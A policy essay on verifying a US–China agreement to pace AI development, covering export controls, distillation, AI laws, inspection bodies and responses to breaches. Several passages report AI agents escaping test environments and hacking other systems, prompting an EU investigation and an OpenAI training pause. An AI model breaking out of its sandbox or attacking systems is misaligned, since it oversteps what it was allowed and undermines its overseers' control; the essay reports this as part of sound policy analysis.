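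### Problems with trade pressure

Beijing may not want American chips enough to accept monitoring in return. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was offering China chips it did not want. The Trump administration lifted its outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but an opinion piece in The Washington Times that May noted that nobody had completed a sale and that the US commerce secretary partly blamed Chinese policy. Chinese companies plainly do want American chips, since smugglers have brought in so many. A threat to withhold the chips would therefore matter more to these companies than to a government determined to make its own.

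China can also retaliate. It has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need, and Asia Society says both sides now have leverage in the contest over export controls. Rhodium Group read Washington's 2025 decision to let sales of an earlier chip, the H20, resume as partly an admission that Chinese pressure worked. The two governments have since made a trade truce based on not using such restrictions, and in Shenzhen they agreed to continue it. Threatening to restrict trade would endanger the truce before the talks had produced anything.

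A threat is also useless for bargaining unless China can do something to end it. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow it down, but they give it no reason to sign an agreement. The AI Overwatch Act would raise a similar problem, because a president cannot easily offer to lift a ban on chip sales that Congress has written into law.

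Finally, a country that signs under pressure still wants what it wanted before. G therefore stays high in the deterrence condition, and monitors would have to be better at detecting cheating than in an agreement both sides wanted. Goldstein and Salib are probably right about second place, but pressure looks more likely to get China to negotiate than to keep it compliant afterwards. An offer to relax controls in stages, as inspectors confirmed each declaration, would give it a continuing reason to comply.

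### Export controls and distillation as bargaining matters

American policy on chips has changed too often for China to know what the United States is offering. In January 2026, Washington began deciding some chip exports case by case. Weeks later it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, and around the same time it let TSMC ship American chipmaking tools to the company's factories in China. CEPA, a think tank, describes these moves and adds that a Supreme Court ruling against some of the president's tariffs could make export controls one of his main remaining sources of leverage. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened the controls again. Yet its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu.

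Keeping them off the agenda made it easier to agree on a hotline, but a chip agreement would have to address them. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled chips, which would reveal the smuggling networks and their customers to American prosecutors. China would therefore have a reason to omit those chips, which inspectors would find hardest to trace. The simplest remedy is an amnesty for chips that reached China before an agreed date, but it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept one.

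On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", but the AI talks went ahead, as Huxiu points out. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

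This disagreement matters for bargaining. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, American companies could slow down alone and China would slow down with them, at least for a while. Otherwise, slowing down without an agreement would give up the American lead. American negotiators may also want any agreement to ban distillation, because it gets round limits on training compute. Chip monitors would be poorly placed to enforce that ban, because the best evidence is in the American companies' customer records, which show who is buying unusually large numbers of answers.

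### What the law lets governments see

A government cannot promise that its companies will admit foreign inspectors unless it can make them. The Chinese government probably can. Its 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering many public services, though they cover what models produce, not how much compute they use. Prescott recalls that the US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model in the summer of 2026 and soon lifted the restrictions. So the US government can intervene forcefully, but it has no standing system for examining what companies do.

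The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have its own experts evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documents must include the compute used for training, but the Act gives the Commission no routine way to check that figure against a count of chips or a log of computing jobs.

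The Act also excludes military uses and, generally, research and testing before a model goes on the market. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers begin only after the stage that a pacing agreement would need to control.

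| Law or proposal | Status | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Documents, including total training compute, and the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced in December 2026 | Whatever embedded evaluators can see inside a company |
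| California's SB 27 | Proposed | How a company divides its compute between research and other work |
| Chip Security Act | In the House's defence bill | Where exported chips are |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Circulating in Congress | Models, through outside evaluators |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Disclosed risks and incidents, and the results of independent checks |

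Only SB 27 and the Chip Security Act are mainly about compute, and neither is law. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court might well accept evidence of such a risk for a finished model, but that evidence would be hard to produce for a training run that had just begun. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates consider the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

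Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and wants to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of these requires counting chips. The compact could still help with monitoring by getting countries other than the United States and China to accept independent checks in principle.

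Domestic laws create records that a later agreement could use, although they do not give rival governments access. Foreign inspectors would learn much more from a company that had kept job records for a domestic regulator for two years than from one that began keeping them when the inspectors arrived.

### What companies and host countries want

Chip makers want to sell to China. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, and in 2025 almost half of Qualcomm's sales went to companies based in China, according to Lawfare. The US government has little leverage over them as a customer, since Nvidia reports no revenue from federal prime contracts. But these companies could gain from monitoring if the government allowed them to export chips that report their location and banned the export of those that don't.

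Chinese customers might refuse to buy chips that report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking features or a back door. Beijing sees a chip that reports to an American company or agency as a surveillance device, so location checks would probably require an agreement between the two countries, with servers run by both.

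Cloud companies need income from the chips they have bought. García Herrero reports that the largest companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds by late September 2026, and that investors were charging them more to borrow. A rule that moves chips from research to customers would suit these companies reasonably well, but a cap on total compute would leave them with debts on data centres they could not fill or finish. An agreement would work much better if cloud companies cooperated, because inspectors would need their billing records.

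Developers are divided over pacing AI development. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one broke out of its test environment, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. But that decision covered only its own models, and OpenAI could reverse it at any time. Leicht notes that not every leading company supports pacing, and that the risk could remain almost as high if one major developer kept going. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also face antitrust claims, which gives them a legitimate reason to want a law.

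Countries that host data centres for others would have to admit the inspectors, but they have been left out of the talks, which is García Herrero's main complaint. Hosting also carries dangers, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A host might welcome an agreement that made its data centres less threatening to either power, but not one that published their addresses.

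Opposition is growing inside the United States too. Roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres, and local resistance blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. This opposition may make it easier for politicians to support a limit on new compute, even though people who object to their electricity bills are not asking for arms control.

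### Who would inspect

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that each government needs inspectors who can find cheating without learning enough to exploit what they see. Nothing in the September texts indicates how much either government would let the other see. Three kinds of inspectorate would handle this trade-off differently.

| Who inspects | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each country inspects the other | Neither has to trust a third party's competence | Inspectors may also work for intelligence agencies |
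| A joint body with staff from both | Both see the same evidence | Either side can block a decision |
| An international agency | It can report a verdict and keep the details | It needs funding and access, and either side may infiltrate it |

The United States and Russia inspected each other directly under their missile treaties. Direct inspection is probably the fastest arrangement to set up, because it needs no new organisation. An international agency would suit an agreement that included host countries, but the agency would take years to recruit people who understand data centres. The two governments could start with their own inspectors and have an agency take over later.

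The voting rules matter at least as much as the staff. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the accused country cannot block it alone. A joint US–Chinese body could similarly let each side order a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent. The test-ban talks suggest the two sides would argue about that number, but they would not have to argue about whether each suspicion justified an inspection.

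### What would follow a breach

The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. An agreement between them therefore needs responses that each side can carry out alone and that both have described in advance.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows one way around the veto. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a complaint from any participant would bring back the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China rejected the result. If the United States relaxed export controls as part of an AI deal, the same design could restore them automatically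 when China failed to explain a violation.

China would need an equivalent, and the simplest is permission to match a violation. Suppose inspectors found that one side had used 300,000 hidden H100s for a year. The other side could then run 600,000 extra H100s for six months, which is the same amount of compute. This needs no vote and is proportionate. But it would not undo a dangerous model that the hidden chips had already trained, and it would speed up the research the agreement was meant to slow. Matching therefore works best against small violations, with the threat of losing trade or the whole agreement reserved for large ones.

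A response also has to allow for mistakes. A sensible procedure would give the accused side a few days to explain a discrepancy and then allow a site inspection, with penalties only if the discrepancy remained. This delay uses up some of the time monitors have to catch a cheater. If inspectors take 30 days to notice a hidden cluster and the two governments argue for another 60, the cheater has 90 days and needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations, instead of the 96,000 it would need in 30 days.

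### Possible first steps

Neither government is ready to negotiate such an agreement, but they could take smaller steps that do not depend on one.

| First step | What each side would reveal | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That a model did something dangerous, and as much detail as the sender chooses | Very little, unless the other side has evidence of its own |
| Exchange of chip data | The number and type of chips, and perhaps their location | Whether the declared total roughly fits sales records and intelligence |
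| Joint trials of verification tools | How well the tools work at a site with no secrets | Error rates that both sides accept, but nothing about compliance |

Incident reporting is the easiest form of monitoring to accept because both governments have already agreed to it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency. Experts in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, see cybersecurity as one area where the two countries share weaknesses. The channel's usefulness will depend on the threshold for reporting an incident. AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of unexpected model behaviour in September, so a low threshold would overwhelm the officials receiving reports, while a high one might leave them with none for years. Officials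 also could not tell whether a year without reports meant that nothing had happened or that incidents had been concealed, unless an agent had attacked systems in their own country and left traces there.

An exchange of chip data would be far more useful for an eventual agreement, but would also reveal more. The United States could compare a Chinese declaration with its own estimates. For example, if China had declared 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, American analysts would have noticed that this was about equal to Epoch AI's total of about 2 million minus the smuggled chips. The two governments could begin with national totals for chips above a certain speed, which would reveal little about any one site, and add locations later.

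Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Joint trials of monitoring equipment, like the nuclear experiment of 1988, would fit into the same dialogue. Each country could let the other install power sensors and network taps in a small civilian data centre, then try to hide a training run from that equipment.

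Such trials would cost little and reveal almost nothing, and a government could take part without accepting any limit on AI. They would also test the most uncertain part of the technical case, since nobody has yet attacked these tools at full scale. The main political objection is that each side would learn how to evade the other's equipment. But it is better for inspectors to discover a weakness in a trial than to rely on equipment that a rival already knows how to fool, and both governments could keep some of their tests secret.
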